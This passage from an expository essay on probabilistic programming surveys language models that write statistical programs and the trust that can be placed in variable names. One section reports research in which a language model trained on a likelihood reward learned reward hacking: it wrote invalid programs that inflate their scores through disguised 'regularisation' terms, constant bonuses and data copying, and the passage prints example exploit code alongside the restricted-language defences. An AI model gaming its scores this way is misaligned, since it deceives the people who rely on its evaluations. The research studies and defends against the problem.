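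Of these methods, this one comes closest to inference that keeps up with a person's edits, but it handles only a narrow range of models. The latent variables must be continuous, which excludes the alarm program, and the observations must be independent given the latent variables. Before correction, the network always outputs a single bell-shaped distribution, so it cannot represent two separate explanations. An earlier network could read the text of arbitrary probabilistic programs, but according to Ko and Domke it matched the accuracy of sampling only after further fitting to each task.

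Falling back on MCMC avoids the problem of outdated weights. For the human-decision model, MCMC took about 57 seconds for each dataset it solved, compared with 0.4 seconds for the network, training included. MCMC may well be faster for someone revising a model of one dataset, since the network's advantage comes from reusing it many times.

### Data that the program could not have produced

Suppose the satellite analyst has not yet allowed for clerks who enter the period in hours, and her program describes each entry as the true period in minutes plus a small error. An entry of 24 for a geosynchronous satellite is then far outside anything the program generates. A sampler that converges would still return the posterior that the program implies, and if that posterior is absurd, she can trace it to the line about recording errors. A network's training data would include nothing like this entry,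 and *BayesFlow 2* warns that the network's answer may not correspond to any Bayesian update of the model. If it does not, reading the program will not explain the answer or help her find the mistake.

Networks can fail in this way while appearing confident. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes how a storm-surge network might confidently underestimate the peak of a rare Category 5 hurricane, a "silent failure" that only diagnostics would reveal. That example is hypothetical, but Li and colleagues measured the effect by comparing a network's answers with reference posteriors. The answers were generally much less accurate for datasets that failed the first check than for those that passed. The exception was the model of yes-or-no outcomes, where all the test data came from the same prior as the training data.

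Simulation-based calibration offers little protection here. Bürkner pointed out at StanCon that a clean result mostly shows that the training went well. His group instead looks for real datasets with unusual summaries. Li and colleagues do much the same, but caution that a typical summary does not guarantee a good posterior.

A program that once fit the data can also stop fitting as the data change. The noise in gravitational-wave detectors changes during an observing run, so a network trained on noise from the first weeks may be out of date by the end, even if nobody has edited the program. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) addresses this by training on synthetic noise rather than relying only on recordings from the start of the run.

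Importance weights can bring a network's estimates back to the posterior that the program implies, but if the program is wrong, that posterior is wrong too. It is often better to add the missing process to the program, as the analyst did for clerks who enter hours, and then retrain. A more general version is to include some contaminated data in the simulations. According to *BayesFlow 2*, this slightly reduces accuracy on clean data but lets the network tolerate far more outliers.

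*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) aims to learn the form of the contamination in the data. It assumes that the program's latent variables keep their physical meaning and that something the program leaves out has distorted the data. These assumptions are reasonable when a sensor is faulty or a clerk records data carelessly, but matching the simulated data to the real data does not by itself show that they hold.

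## Programs written by machines from data and text

In most of the examples so far, a person wrote the program and a machine computed with it. Machines can also write the program, either by searching for one that fits the data or by using a language model to generate it. People can then read and edit what the machine has learned.

### Searching a small language

Search works best in a language with few words. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) uses one for time series such as monthly sales. This language has five basic parts: a constant level, a linear trend, a repeating pattern, smooth variation and random noise. Programs combine these parts by addition, multiplication and change points, where one pattern gives way to another. In simplified notation, a program for sales that grow every year and peak every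 December is `trend + periodic(12)`.

The search looks for programs with a high posterior probability:

*p*(program | data) ∝ *p*(program) · *p*(data | program)

The first factor is a prior over programs, defined by a random procedure that builds them piece by piece. It chooses each basic part with probability 0.14, addition or multiplication with probability 0.135 each, and a change point with probability 0.03. A program that contains only a trend has a prior probability of 0.14. One that adds a repeating pattern to the trend has a prior probability of 0.135 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0026, so the data must be 53 times as probable under it for the two programs to have equal posterior probability.

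The second factor, the marginal likelihood, tends to be low for a very flexible program because such a program spreads its probability over many datasets that never occurred.

The search is a form of Metropolis–Hastings that changes programs instead of numbers:

1. Pick a random point in the current program and cut off the piece there.
2. Fill the gap with a new piece from the same random procedure that defines the prior.
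3. Accept the new program with probability min(1, (*m*/*m*′) · (*L*′/*L*)), where *L* and *L*′ are the old and new marginal likelihoods, and *m* and *m*′ count the points at which each program could be cut.

The prior doesn't appear in the third step because the second step already draws pieces in proportion to it. Saad and colleagues proved that a long enough search visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability.

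They ran it on airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960 and kept 60 programs. Of these, 95% contained a linear trend, 95% a repeating pattern and 22% a change point. An analyst can take each share as the probability that the data have that feature. In tests on five real series with known features and one flat line, the shares were always above 50% for features that were present and below 50% for those that were absent. The programs also forecast better than five common methods on five of seven series, but on wheat prices their error was 50% larger than that of a straight line.

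The individual programs are less tidy than these summaries. One of the 60 contained two overlapping trends and two sources of noise, a combination few people would write. An analyst who disagrees with the result would have 60 programs to correct. Editing the prior is easier. For example, she could raise the 0.03 if she knows that the industry was deregulated halfway through the data.

The computation needed for search grows quickly. Even this small language allows 75 structures with two basic parts, 2,250 with three and about 3.5 million with five, not counting the choice of numbers inside them. Each step also computes a marginal likelihood, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations. The search settled within about ten seconds on series of 150 to 180 observations, but on a series of 1,000 it was still improving when time ran out. A general language such as Church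 has a far larger vocabulary, and a random change to a Church program will usually break it or make no sense.

### Learned models of tables

The same group used a second small language for tables. A program in this language sorts the columns into blocks and, within each block, sorts the rows into clusters. Columns in different blocks are independent. Within a cluster, each column has its own simple distribution.

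BayesDB builds models of this kind from a table and answers queries about them. In the satellite catalogue, the type of orbit and the period would belong to the same block. One cluster might contain geosynchronous satellites with periods close to 1,440 minutes, and an entry of 24 would be very improbable there. A query for the least probable periods can therefore find the clerk's mistake, even though nobody wrote a rule about periods. Users can also ask which columns are related, or have BayesDB fill in a missing value.

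These models can find relationships that ordinary statistics miss. In data on cars, Saad and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between an engine's compression ratio and whether it had a turbocharger. Their programs gave a 98% probability that the two were related, and turbocharged engines did have a different average ratio. For unrelated pairs of columns in medical data, the programs gave probabilities from 0% to 26%.

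Only the columns in such a program have meaningful names. The clusters are numbered, so a reader has to look at the rows in cluster 3 to guess what they have in common. The search also can't introduce a clerk who confuses hours with minutes, because the language can't represent clerks. Language models can supply both the names and the background knowledge.

### One sentence from text to posterior

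Wong, Grand and colleagues used a language model only as a translator in *From Word Models to World Models* (2023). A person writes a program that describes how some part of the world works, and the language model translates English sentences into statements in the program's language. They tried this with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and a version of the Church program about tug-of-war. Current models write code much better than Codex did.

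Suppose a coach says that a player called Gabe is "pretty strong". The sentence passes through four steps, and a person can intervene at each one.

1. Somebody has already written the tug-of-war program, in which strength follows a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. The coach can dispute these numbers or add a cause that the program lacks, such as fatigue.
2. The user marks the sentence as an observation. A question would instead become a query.
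3. Codex receives the program, a few example translations and the sentence, and writes a line of code. In one of the examples, it translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, which gives `(condition (> (strength 'gabe) 60))`. The coach can change the 60.
4. Church simulates many tournaments, discards those that break the condition and computes its answers from the rest. The coach can compare these answers with her own judgement.

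Before the coach speaks, Gabe has a 50% chance of beating a random opponent if both pull as hard as they can. Afterwards the chance is 85%. If the coach changes the 60 to 70, it becomes 92%.

The line also contains an assumption that is easy to overlook. It rules out any strength of 60 or less, so even if Gabe goes on to lose every match, the program has to blame laziness or strong opponents. Somebody who wants to allow for a mistaken coach could write this instead:

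```
(condition (flip (if (> (strength 'gabe) 60) 0.8 0.1)))
```

Here `flip` is a weighted coin. The line means that the coach would call 80% of the players above 60 "pretty strong", and 10% of the others. Gabe's chance of beating a random opponent is now 74%, and later defeats can lower the program's estimate of his strength.

In the published example, Codex translated an account of how Josh beat two players separately and then both together. None of the sentences contained "won" or "against", but Codex still used the function `won-against` each time. Church then ran 1,000 simulations and estimated that Gabe, a newcomer with no record, had a 24% chance of beating Josh. The translation lost some of the meaning, such as the hint in "even working as a team" that the two losers had cooperated well. Wong and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the idea, so the examples don't measure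 how often such translations are correct.

### A new program for each situation

A fixed tug-of-war program has no place for an energy drink or an injured shoulder. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, therefore had a language model write a new program for every situation. They call this design a model synthesis architecture. Their version used Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion weights, and WebPPL, a probabilistic language related to Church. It works in five steps:

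1. Translate the observations and questions into code, using functions that don't exist yet.
2. Write down relevant background knowledge in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. List the concepts in this description and which of them depend on which.
4. Write a program that defines all the missing functions.
5. Run the program and answer the questions from the posterior.

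In the first three steps, Llama can produce several candidates and score them, and the system passes only the best to the next step. For the program, the system takes the first candidate that runs.

The researchers tested how closely the answers matched people's judgements about invented sports tournaments. One group of 78 people read detailed descriptions of how each sport worked, and another of 80 read vague ones. In a third experiment, 20 people judged tournaments with added comments from other participants, such as "Ness took an energy drink". All participants estimated things like an athlete's strength, the effort put into one match and the result of the next. The main baseline was Llama itself, which answered the same questions either directly or after reasoning in words.

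The synthesized programs matched people's judgements about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They generally matched those judgements better than Llama alone did, by the widest margin when comments were added. The programs and Llama alone did about equally well on an unfamiliar skiing-and-shooting event. Llama alone tended to overreact to surprises, sometimes reversing its ranking of two athletes after one unexpected result. A program with explicit priors is less likely to do this.

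Resembling people is a different goal from being right, and these tournaments had no true answers to check against. The baseline was also weak by current standards. The researchers expect newer reasoning models to be better both at doing the task directly and at writing programs, but it isn't clear which improvement would be larger.

The programs contained mistakes too. When Llama wrote background text in which the result depended on a team's average speed, its code sometimes didn't compute an average. Llama also copied heavily from the example programs in its prompt. It could not express that a pulled shoulder affects only later matches until the researchers gave it a small library of functions for "before" and "after".

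### Proposing and criticising statistical models

When there is a real dataset, the machine can test its program against the data and revise it. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) automates Box's loop, the cycle in which a statistician builds a model, fits it, looks for its flaws and revises it. The system uses two copies of GPT-4. The first reads a description of the dataset and its columns and writes a program in PyMC. After the engine has fitted the program, the second copy compares simulated data with the real data and suggests changes. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reproduces the prompts from a later version, the first copy also receives its previous program from the second round onwards.

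RefineStat, the system from Kanda and colleagues, does similar work with a single small model of seven or eight billion weights. Small models often write probabilistic programs that don't run, so RefineStat checks each statement as the model writes it. Each statement must follow the grammar, use a distribution and parameter names that exist in PyMC, refer only to variables already defined, and give values of the right type and range. If a statement fails, the model writes it again.

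| How the program was generated | Share that ran successfully |
|---|---|
| Without constraints | 11% |
| With grammar checks only | 21% |
| With all of RefineStat's checks | 50% |

These checks most often fixed wrong parameter names. But they would not catch a variance used in place of a standard deviation, such as 9 instead of 3, because both numbers are valid standard deviations.

A program that runs then faces seven diagnostics, including R-hat, effective sample size and divergences, and has to pass at least five. If it fails, the language model first rewrites the likelihood and later the prior. Among the programs that pass, RefineStat chooses the one that best predicts observations left out of the fit:

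score = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | all the data except *y*ᵢ)

The diagnostics have to be checked before the score because a failed inference can produce a misleading score. On one dataset, an unconstrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote a program that scored −21.6, better than the expert's −26.5. But the program's R-hat was 4.13, so the chains were far from agreeing and the score was meaningless.

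Kanda and colleagues compared four authors on five datasets. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Expert | GPT-4 with critic | OpenAI o3 | RefineStat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.4 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Ages and lengths of dugongs | 22.4 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| Breeding peregrine falcons | −112.6 | −173.1 | −133.3 | −114.3 |
| Heart surgery on infants | −39.7 | −38.0 | −38.7 | −46.5 |
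| Simulated counts | −26.5 | not tested | −35.0 | −23.4 |

GPT-4 with a critic slightly outscored the expert on three of its four datasets but did far worse on the falcons. RefineStat came close to the expert on the falcons with a much smaller model. On the dugongs, RefineStat scored 14 below the expert, a result its paper calls "slightly lower". The scores are logarithms, though, so the 27 measurements were about a million times as probable under the expert's program, a factor of about 1.7 for each animal.

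These are standard teaching datasets, and a language model may have seen good programs for them in training. Kanda and colleagues changed how the data was presented and how the prompts were worded for one model and got similar results, which is some evidence against memorisation. All the models in the table are far behind those of late 2026, so the share of programs that fail to run is weak evidence about current systems.

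The score measures prediction only, so it can't settle what causes what, and some programs raise it without fitting the data at all.

### Programs that predict what an action will do

An agent can use a program called a world model to predict the results of its actions before it chooses one. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder, an open language model with 480 billion weights, write a world model for each of seven text environments. These included mazes, household chores, online shopping and the word game Wordle.

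PatchWorld selects up to 60 examples from logs of earlier attempts, covering both successes and failures, and Qwen writes a Python program from them. The program keeps track of what the agent has learned so far, such as which drawers are open, and predicts the next message from the environment. PatchWorld replays other logs through the program and gives Qwen the code with up to 16 wrong predictions. It accepts a new version only if that version makes fewer or less severe errors across all the replayed logs. Without these repairs, one version of the system completed 65% of tasks instead of 73%.

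In the main test, an agent considered up to eight actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and a language model picked one.

| World model | Tasks completed, average of seven environments |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4% |
| Qwen predicts each result | 75.7% |
| PatchWorld program | 76.4% |
| PoE-World, an earlier program-writing system | 69.3% |
| WorldCoder, another earlier system | 64.4% |

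The program matched Qwen's predictions and saved about 64,000 tokens of prediction per task. But it beat an agent with no world model by only two percentage points. The maze scores are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were only six test mazes. If so, one maze moves the average by 2.4 points. On household chores, agents with the program completed 6% of tasks, compared with 17.5% for agents without a world model. The test is therefore better evidence that a program can replace a language model as a predictor than that the agent needed predictions.

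A more accurate predictor was not always more useful. When Bai and colleagues added a table of memorised messages, the program predicted the wording of new messages better, but the agent completed 72.9% of tasks instead of 76.4%.

PatchWorld's programs are also deterministic. If the agent hasn't looked inside a drawer, the program can't represent a 30% chance that the drawer contains an apple. According to Bai and colleagues, an earlier system called POMDP Coder learns probabilistic programs, but it needs logs that include the hidden state, such as the contents of every closed drawer.

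People can read these programs and correct a rule, but Qwen returns a complete new program in every round of repairs. The new program could omit someone's correction, and PatchWorld would detect this only if one of the logs tested that rule.

### Whose knowledge is in the program?

A language model chooses the variables, the connections and most of the numbers from what is stored in its weights. Critics can therefore object that people can read the program but not the process that produced it. In one of the canoe-racing programs, for example, Llama wrote that weak athletes have an 80% chance of making little effort in a race, and strong athletes only 5%, although the description mentioned no connection between strength and effort. With these numbers, the program will tend to infer from a lazy performance that an athlete is weak.

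*Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example outside language, a robot system that simulates whether an object will stay where somebody puts it. A model that processes images and text uses the scene to estimate a mean and a spread for each object's weight, friction and other properties. In their controlled tests, the researchers replaced these estimates with their own values, so the tests don't show how good the estimates are.

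One reply is that nobody can inspect a human expert's brain either. Readers can check the engineer's claim that heat sets off the alarm with probability 0.3 without doing so. Similarly, a rowing coach can change Llama's 80% to 20%, and the engine will compute every answer from the new number without using Llama's weights.

This works for what the program contains, but a reader can easily miss what it leaves out. If a language model had written the alarm program without heat waves, every line would look sensible, and the reader would notice the omission only if she thought of heat waves herself.

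Data can expose such omissions. Suppose one candidate program includes heat waves and another leaves them out, and both are otherwise the same. The first predicts an alarm on 32% of hot days and the second on 2.8%. If records show three alarms on ten hot days, the data are about 125 times as probable under the first program. There is no need to pick a single winner, since the engine can weight the answer from each candidate *M*ₖ by its posterior probability:

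*p*(answer | data) = Σₖ *p*(answer | *M*ₖ, data) · *p*(*M*ₖ | data)

This comparison requires records that include the temperature and at least one candidate that includes heat, and neither is guaranteed. A program written for a single canoe tournament can be tested on only a few races, too few to settle whether weak athletes make less effort. Candidates from the same language model are also often too similar. Wong, Collins and colleagues found too little variety among their synthesized programs, and Zou and Liu similarly found that repeated requests for priors produced nearly the same errors.

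Generating more candidate programs can take little compute, but it doesn't necessarily add new ideas. When a language model writes a program, it assigns probabilities to alternatives for each token. Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, keep these probabilities for digits and operators and use them to draw many variants of one program without running the language model again. This raised accuracy by up to 7% on tasks such as school mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. For the alarm program, such variants might replace 0.3 with 0.4, but none would introduce a heat wave. Asking different language models, or people with different experience, is more likely to yield a program that includes one.

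The objection is weaker when the language model has less to decide. In the 2023 tug-of-war example, a person wrote the whole program and Codex chose only how to translate each sentence. The search by Saad and colleagues uses no language model, and the designers' preferences are visible as a few probabilities in the prior. But somebody has to write the tug-of-war program or design the small language, and neither system can handle a situation its designers didn't foresee.

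Correcting a program does not change the weights of the model that wrote it. If a coach changes the 80% to 20% today, Llama may well write 80% again for tomorrow's tournament. To make the correction last, she would have to keep it somewhere that Llama reads before it writes, such as a library of approved functions. The functions for "before" and "after" worked this way. Once they were in the examples, Llama could use them for injuries in new tournaments.

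## Programs that raise their score without fitting the data

Systems that write probabilistic programs often compare candidates by score, the logarithm of the probability that each program gives to the observed data. In a valid program, the probabilities of all possible datasets add up to 1, so giving more to one dataset means giving less to others. Most probabilistic languages don't enforce this, so a program can raise its score by giving more probability to every dataset.

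Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, named this problem and proposed a way to prevent it. If *Z*(*y*) is the marginal likelihood that a program gives to a dataset *y*, the program exhibits likelihood hacking when

Σ *Z*(*y*) ≠ 1, summed over every possible dataset *y*

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The simplest example adds a density to itself:

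```
b = sample(normal(0, 1))
observe(normal(b, 1), y)                   # valid
observe(normal(b, 1) + normal(b, 1), y)    # invalid replacement
```

The plus sign adds the heights of two identical bell curves, so the area under the result is 2 instead of 1. A valid mixture would give each curve a weight of one half.

Scores are natural logarithms, measured in nats, so one extra nat means that the program gives the data *e* ≈ 2.72 times as much probability. Doubling every density adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the score for any data, and summing ten copies of the density curve would add log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

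The posterior for `b` stays the same because the factor of 2 cancels in Bayes' rule. Someone who used only this program would draw correct conclusions about `b` and have no reason to suspect a fault. But if an engine compares the valid and invalid versions, starting with equal prior probability, the invalid one ends up with two thirds of the posterior probability, although both describe the same model.

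### Rewarding a language model for its score

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn such tricks. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, to write PyMC programs that modeled three yes-or-no observations, such as three coin tosses. Each program's reward was its log marginal likelihood, which PyMC estimated with sequential Monte Carlo. Training adjusted the weights to make programs like the higher-reward ones more likely. At each step, the model wrote about 800 programs, 160 for each of five datasets.

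Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so the researchers could add up a program's probabilities directly. One valid program draws the coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1. It gives a probability of 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails and 1/12 to each of the six mixed outcomes, for a total of 1. Its score is −1.39 nats for three heads and −2.48 for a mixed outcome. No valid program can score above 0 here, because that would require a probability above 1.

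| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with a free score term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the reward ceiling of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share of invalid programs in one check | 12.5% | 20% |

A free score term, `pm.Potential` in PyMC, lets a program's author add any number to its score. A reward of 20 nats means the program gave the data a "probability" of 485 million. Estimation error could raise a valid program's reward slightly above 0, but every program with a reward above 3 nats contained a free score term that inflated it. An audit of 108 programs with positive rewards confirmed that 86 were invalid and was inconclusive for the other 22.

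Both runs had produced an invalid program by step 5, one of the eight checked each time. The rates of 12.5% and 20% come from checks of five to ten programs, so each represents only one or two invalid programs. A larger sample from six runs contained 11 invalid programs out of 961, or 1.1%, while a cruder test flagged 0.8% of 1,400 programs from seven untrained models. One exploit appeared at step 0, presumably before training had changed any weights. The evidence that training spread these exploits is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The clearest sign that it did is that about 4% of programs contained free score terms, while fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models showed any exploit.

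Even so, a small share of invalid programs can do a lot of harm. In the two runs, about two of the 800 programs at each step had impossible scores, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring program from each step would often have kept an invalid one.

### An exploit called "regularisation"

One of the programs that Qwen wrote looks respectable. In the notation of the alarm program, with `add_to_score` in place of `pm.Potential`, it amounts to:

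```
x = sample(normal(0, 2))
p = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))
observe(bernoulli(p), tosses)
regularisation = -10 * log(abs(p - 0.5) + 0.000001)
add_to_score(regularisation)
```

The last two lines of this code add at least 6.9 nats to the score whatever `p` is, because `p` can never be more than 0.5 away from 0.5. They add 23 nats at `p` = 0.6 and 138 at exactly 0.5. They could be mistaken for regularisation, which discourages extreme values, but a proper prior that favoured fair coins would have to take probability away from biased ones.

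This term also distorts the posterior. Three tosses can favour another value of `p` over 0.5 by at most 2.1 nats, so even after three heads the posterior would lie almost entirely at 0.5. Other exploits leave the posterior unchanged. For example, one program added a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplies the probability of every dataset by 10,000.

Other inflated terms had names such as "smoothness" and "bias_prior". Human programmers use similar names for legitimate terms, and the model probably learned them from their code, so the names don't show that it meant to deceive anyone. To spot an inflated term, a reader has to work out what it does to the score, which takes more skill than reading its name.

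Some exploits contain no free score term. In one, the program set the coin's bias from the observed tosses, which made heads certain wherever the data showed heads. It gave each of the eight possible outcomes a probability of 1, for a total of 8. Its score was therefore 0. A valid program could also score 0 on one outcome by ruling out the other seven, so a check for scores above 0 would miss this exploit.

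In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, wrote regression programs in Stan. One program added its squared prediction errors to the score instead of subtracting them, as an ordinary regression does, so worse predictions scored higher. It scored 1,842 nats, compared with an average of −2.9. One prompt included an example that scored the data twice, so the prompts were not entirely neutral. During training, the model settled on a few valid programs with ordinary scores, and exploits did not clearly become more common.

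### Three restrictions and why they work

Karwowski and colleagues prevent likelihood hacking by restricting the language:

1. **Observe each data point exactly once.** The program can't use the value before observing it, which rules out copying the tosses into the coin's bias. Afterwards, the value becomes an ordinary variable. The program can't `observe` anything except data.
2. **Add no free terms to the score.** This removes the false "regularisation" and the constant bonus.
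3. **Use only proper distributions.** The probabilities in each one must add up to 1, so the language has no operation that adds densities. It still allows mixtures.

They proved that no program in a small language with these restrictions can hack its likelihood. The idea is visible with two data points. Suppose the program gives *y*₁ the probability *q*₁(*y*₁) and then gives *y*₂ the probability *q*₂(*y*₂ | *y*₁), which may depend on *y*₁. The total over all datasets is

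Σ *q*₁(*y*₁) · [Σ *q*₂(*y*₂ | *y*₁)] = Σ *q*₁(*y*₁) · 1 = 1

The inner sum, over *y*₂, equals 1 because *q*₂ is a proper distribution, and the outer sum, over *y*₁, equals 1 for the same reason. Latent variables don't change this, since the total is 1 for each of their values and an average of ones is 1. If the program branches, both branches must observe the same data, so the total for each branch is 1 and their weighted average is also 1. The full proof applies this reasoning to every construct in the language.

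Each restriction serves a purpose in the argument. For example, if a program observed a fair coin toss twice, its total would be ¼ + ¼ = ½ rather than 1. Its score would be too low, but the program would still meet the definition of likelihood hacking because its total is wrong.

For valid programs, a better average score on new data really does mean a better fit:

average score = constant − KL(true distribution ‖ program's distribution)

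KL divergence is zero only when the program matches the true distribution, so no program can score higher on average than the true distribution, provided the data are new. A valid program that gives a probability of 1 to the exact data it was written for scores 0 without capturing any general pattern. The PyMC runs computed rewards on the training data, so the three restrictions alone would not have prevented memorisation.

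### Two checkers

SafePyMC examines a PyMC model before inference and rejects free score terms, custom densities, and observations that are not tied to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a collection drawn from the highest-scoring programs and accepted one ordinary coin model. In a larger set of 37,339 programs, it rejected all 116 with positive rewards. Banning `pm.Potential` alone was enough to stop the collected exploits, so these results are less impressive than they sound. None of SafePyMC's three rules obviously covers the program that copies its data into the coin's bias. Python also lets a program alter its own objects while it runs, so no checker of this kind can be complete.

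SafeStan can offer stronger guarantees because Stan is a more restricted language. SafeStan checks the source code before the program runs. Besides the rules for data, it requires every parameter to have exactly one prior, which would also help people who edit programs by hand. For example, it would reject the double prior Modrák introduced while tidying a Stan program. If both priors are centred on the same value, that program's total is only 0.18. SafeStan would not detect his other mistake, a parameter that has a prior but isn't used to predict the data.

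Karwowski and colleagues write in their published abstract that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under training pressure, but their experiments don't establish this. In a 12-step run, they translated the model's PyMC programs into Stan and applied a lighter version of the checker. It penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. A later check found no invalid programs in a sample of 218 from runs with this safeguard, but even at the 1.1% rate of the unprotected runs, we would expect only two or three.

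Another language model, GPT-5.2, also judged 9,203 of the programs and labelled five as likelihood hacking. Nobody counted how many it missed, so the result is weak evidence about whether a careful reader could replace the formal rules.

### What the restrictions cost

Stan, Pyro, WebPPL and several other languages offer free score terms because they have legitimate uses, such as defining a custom prior or a distribution that the language doesn't provide. To estimate what users would lose under a ban, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 existing Stan models and had a language model try to translate each one. They then ran both versions and checked that the results matched.

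SafeStan could handle 721 of the models (62%), 315 of them unchanged and 406 after mechanical changes such as reordering statements. Two additions would bring in a projected 204 more, raising the total to 79.5%. For 164 of these, the obstacle is a flat prior, which gives equal density to every number from minus infinity to infinity. Its density adds up to infinity, so the marginal likelihood is undefined even when the posterior is usable. Replacing the flat prior with a very wide bell curve solves the problem. The other 40 need a built-in instruction for mixtures, which Stan programmers usually write by hand as free score terms.

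The 62% figure depends on where the models came from. Of the 302 models from case studies by the statistician Michael Betancourt, 88% were compatible, compared with 53% of the others. Many models that remain incompatible add up hidden possibilities by hand, for example when estimating an animal population from repeated captures. These models are useful, and the people who write them have no reason to game a score. The ban makes more sense for programs from a system trained to maximise the score than for programs from a trusted statistician.

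### When the inference engine gets the score wrong

The theorem concerns a program's exact marginal likelihood, but most engines can only approximate it. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a system that has a language model write many candidate programs, then weights each program's answer by that program's estimated marginal likelihood.

*Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) showed that these weights can depend on how a model is written, because the system uses the lower bound ℒ from variational inference instead of the true score.

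In the alarm program, for example, the fault and the heat wave are separate variables. If the approximation treats them as independent, the best bound is 0.24 nats below the true score. A programmer could instead draw one variable with four values: neither cause, a fault, a heat wave, or both. The model is the same, but the approximation can now match the posterior exactly, so the best bound equals the true score. The rewritten program would get 27% more weight even though it fits the data no better.

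In Xu's tests, the discrepancy reached a factor of 31.9, or about 3.5 nats, and was sometimes large enough to change which of two models the data appeared to support. Neither way of writing a model was always better. Of the six language models Xu tested, some always used the form that caused trouble in the eight-schools program, and others never did. The choice of language model can therefore affect a program's weight even if its assumptions are the same.

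These programs are all valid, so SafeStan would accept them. A language model trained on the bound could learn to choose whichever form scores higher. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that approximate inference allows new exploits of this sort. Xu addresses this by generating rewritten versions of each program and verifying that they are equivalent. Statistical tests for equivalence are less safe because two different models can pass them.

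### Valid programs that describe the data badly

A program can also have correct probabilities and a correct score but make the wrong assumptions. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models neutral descriptions of statistical problems. Depending on the language model, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran fitted the data clearly worse than a known correct program. A typical mistake was to use a Poisson distribution for counts that vary more than it allows. The Poisson is a proper distribution, so the three restrictions permit it. Ordinary software tests, which check that code runs and returns finite numbers, caught none of these errors.

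Statistical checks did much better. On 200 programs with planted errors, a combination of posterior predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and simulation-based calibration caught 62% and wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs. Also comparing each program's predictions with those of a few standard models raised the detection rate to 78%. Simulation-based calibration alone caught only 5%, as we would expect, since it never uses the real data.

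The results of these checks also helped language models correct their own programs. Seven of the more capable models fixed 84% of their faulty programs with this feedback, compared with 71% after a review by another language model and 46% with no feedback. When the only feedback was that the program had passed its software tests, they fixed 36%, apparently because this suggested that nothing needed fixing.

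Such checks complement the restrictions on the language but can't replace them. One of the most effective checks measures the probability that a program gives to held-out data and tolerates a shortfall of 0.15 nats per observation. A program that doubles its density by adding it to itself gains 0.69 nats on each held-out observation, which is more than enough to hide a poor fit.

Even a valid score can mislead when every candidate program is wrong, because weighting by marginal likelihood tends to give nearly all the weight to the least bad program as data accumulate. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes choosing weights that optimize the programs' combined predictions, so that several flawed programs can compensate for one another's errors.

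## Whether names can be trusted and whether large programs stay readable

The case for using probabilistic programs as a shared language depends on `heat` in the alarm program referring to heat, but the engine computes the same results whatever the variables are called. If somebody renames `fault` as `v1` and `heat` as `v2`, the engine still scores the same four traces and gives `v1` a probability of 0.317 after an alarm.

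In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the names in a model make it look readable without contributing anything to it. Textbooks on causation often show a diagram in which the season influences the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either of these can make the ground wet. With other names, the same diagram and numbers could describe how the season influences a person's exercise and bedroom temperature, and how these affect sleep. Nothing in the mathematics favours one reading over the other. Wentworth argued that checking whether a node called "tree" reliably tracks trees therefore takes the same work as checking an unnamed unit in a neural network. He even saw an advantage in neural networks, because nobody looks at an unnamed unit and assumes they know what it means.

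A wrong name can do harm. If someone swaps the names `fault` and `heat` in the alarm program, the engine reports a 56% chance of a fault after an alarm, and the engineer starts taking apart healthy machines.

### What ties a name to the world

In a handwritten program, a name usually comes with a procedure for deciding when it applies. The factory's programmer might count a day as part of a heat wave if the thermometer passes 35 °C, and take the 0.10 from weather records. The name can still be wrong, for instance if the thermometer breaks, but she knows what to check.

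The name also lets other people contradict her. After the swap, a machine in the program has a fault 10% of the time, and anyone with the maintenance records can see that the real figure is 2%. Nobody could check a claim that `v1` is true 10% of the time. Wentworth agreed that the problem is worse in learned models than in handwritten code of the same size. But he pointed out that variables in large programs often come to hold something other than what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

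The structure of a program also limits what a variable can stand for. Suppose the factory has two machines, and the program gives each its own `fault` but draws `heat` once for both. It then predicts that both alarms sound together 1.1% of the time, about 3.4 times as often as if they were independent. If the records match this rate, the machines probably share some cause, and `heat` can't stand for something that affects only one of them. But a power surge would also reach both machines, so the structure alone doesn't show whether `heat` stands for a surge or a heat wave.

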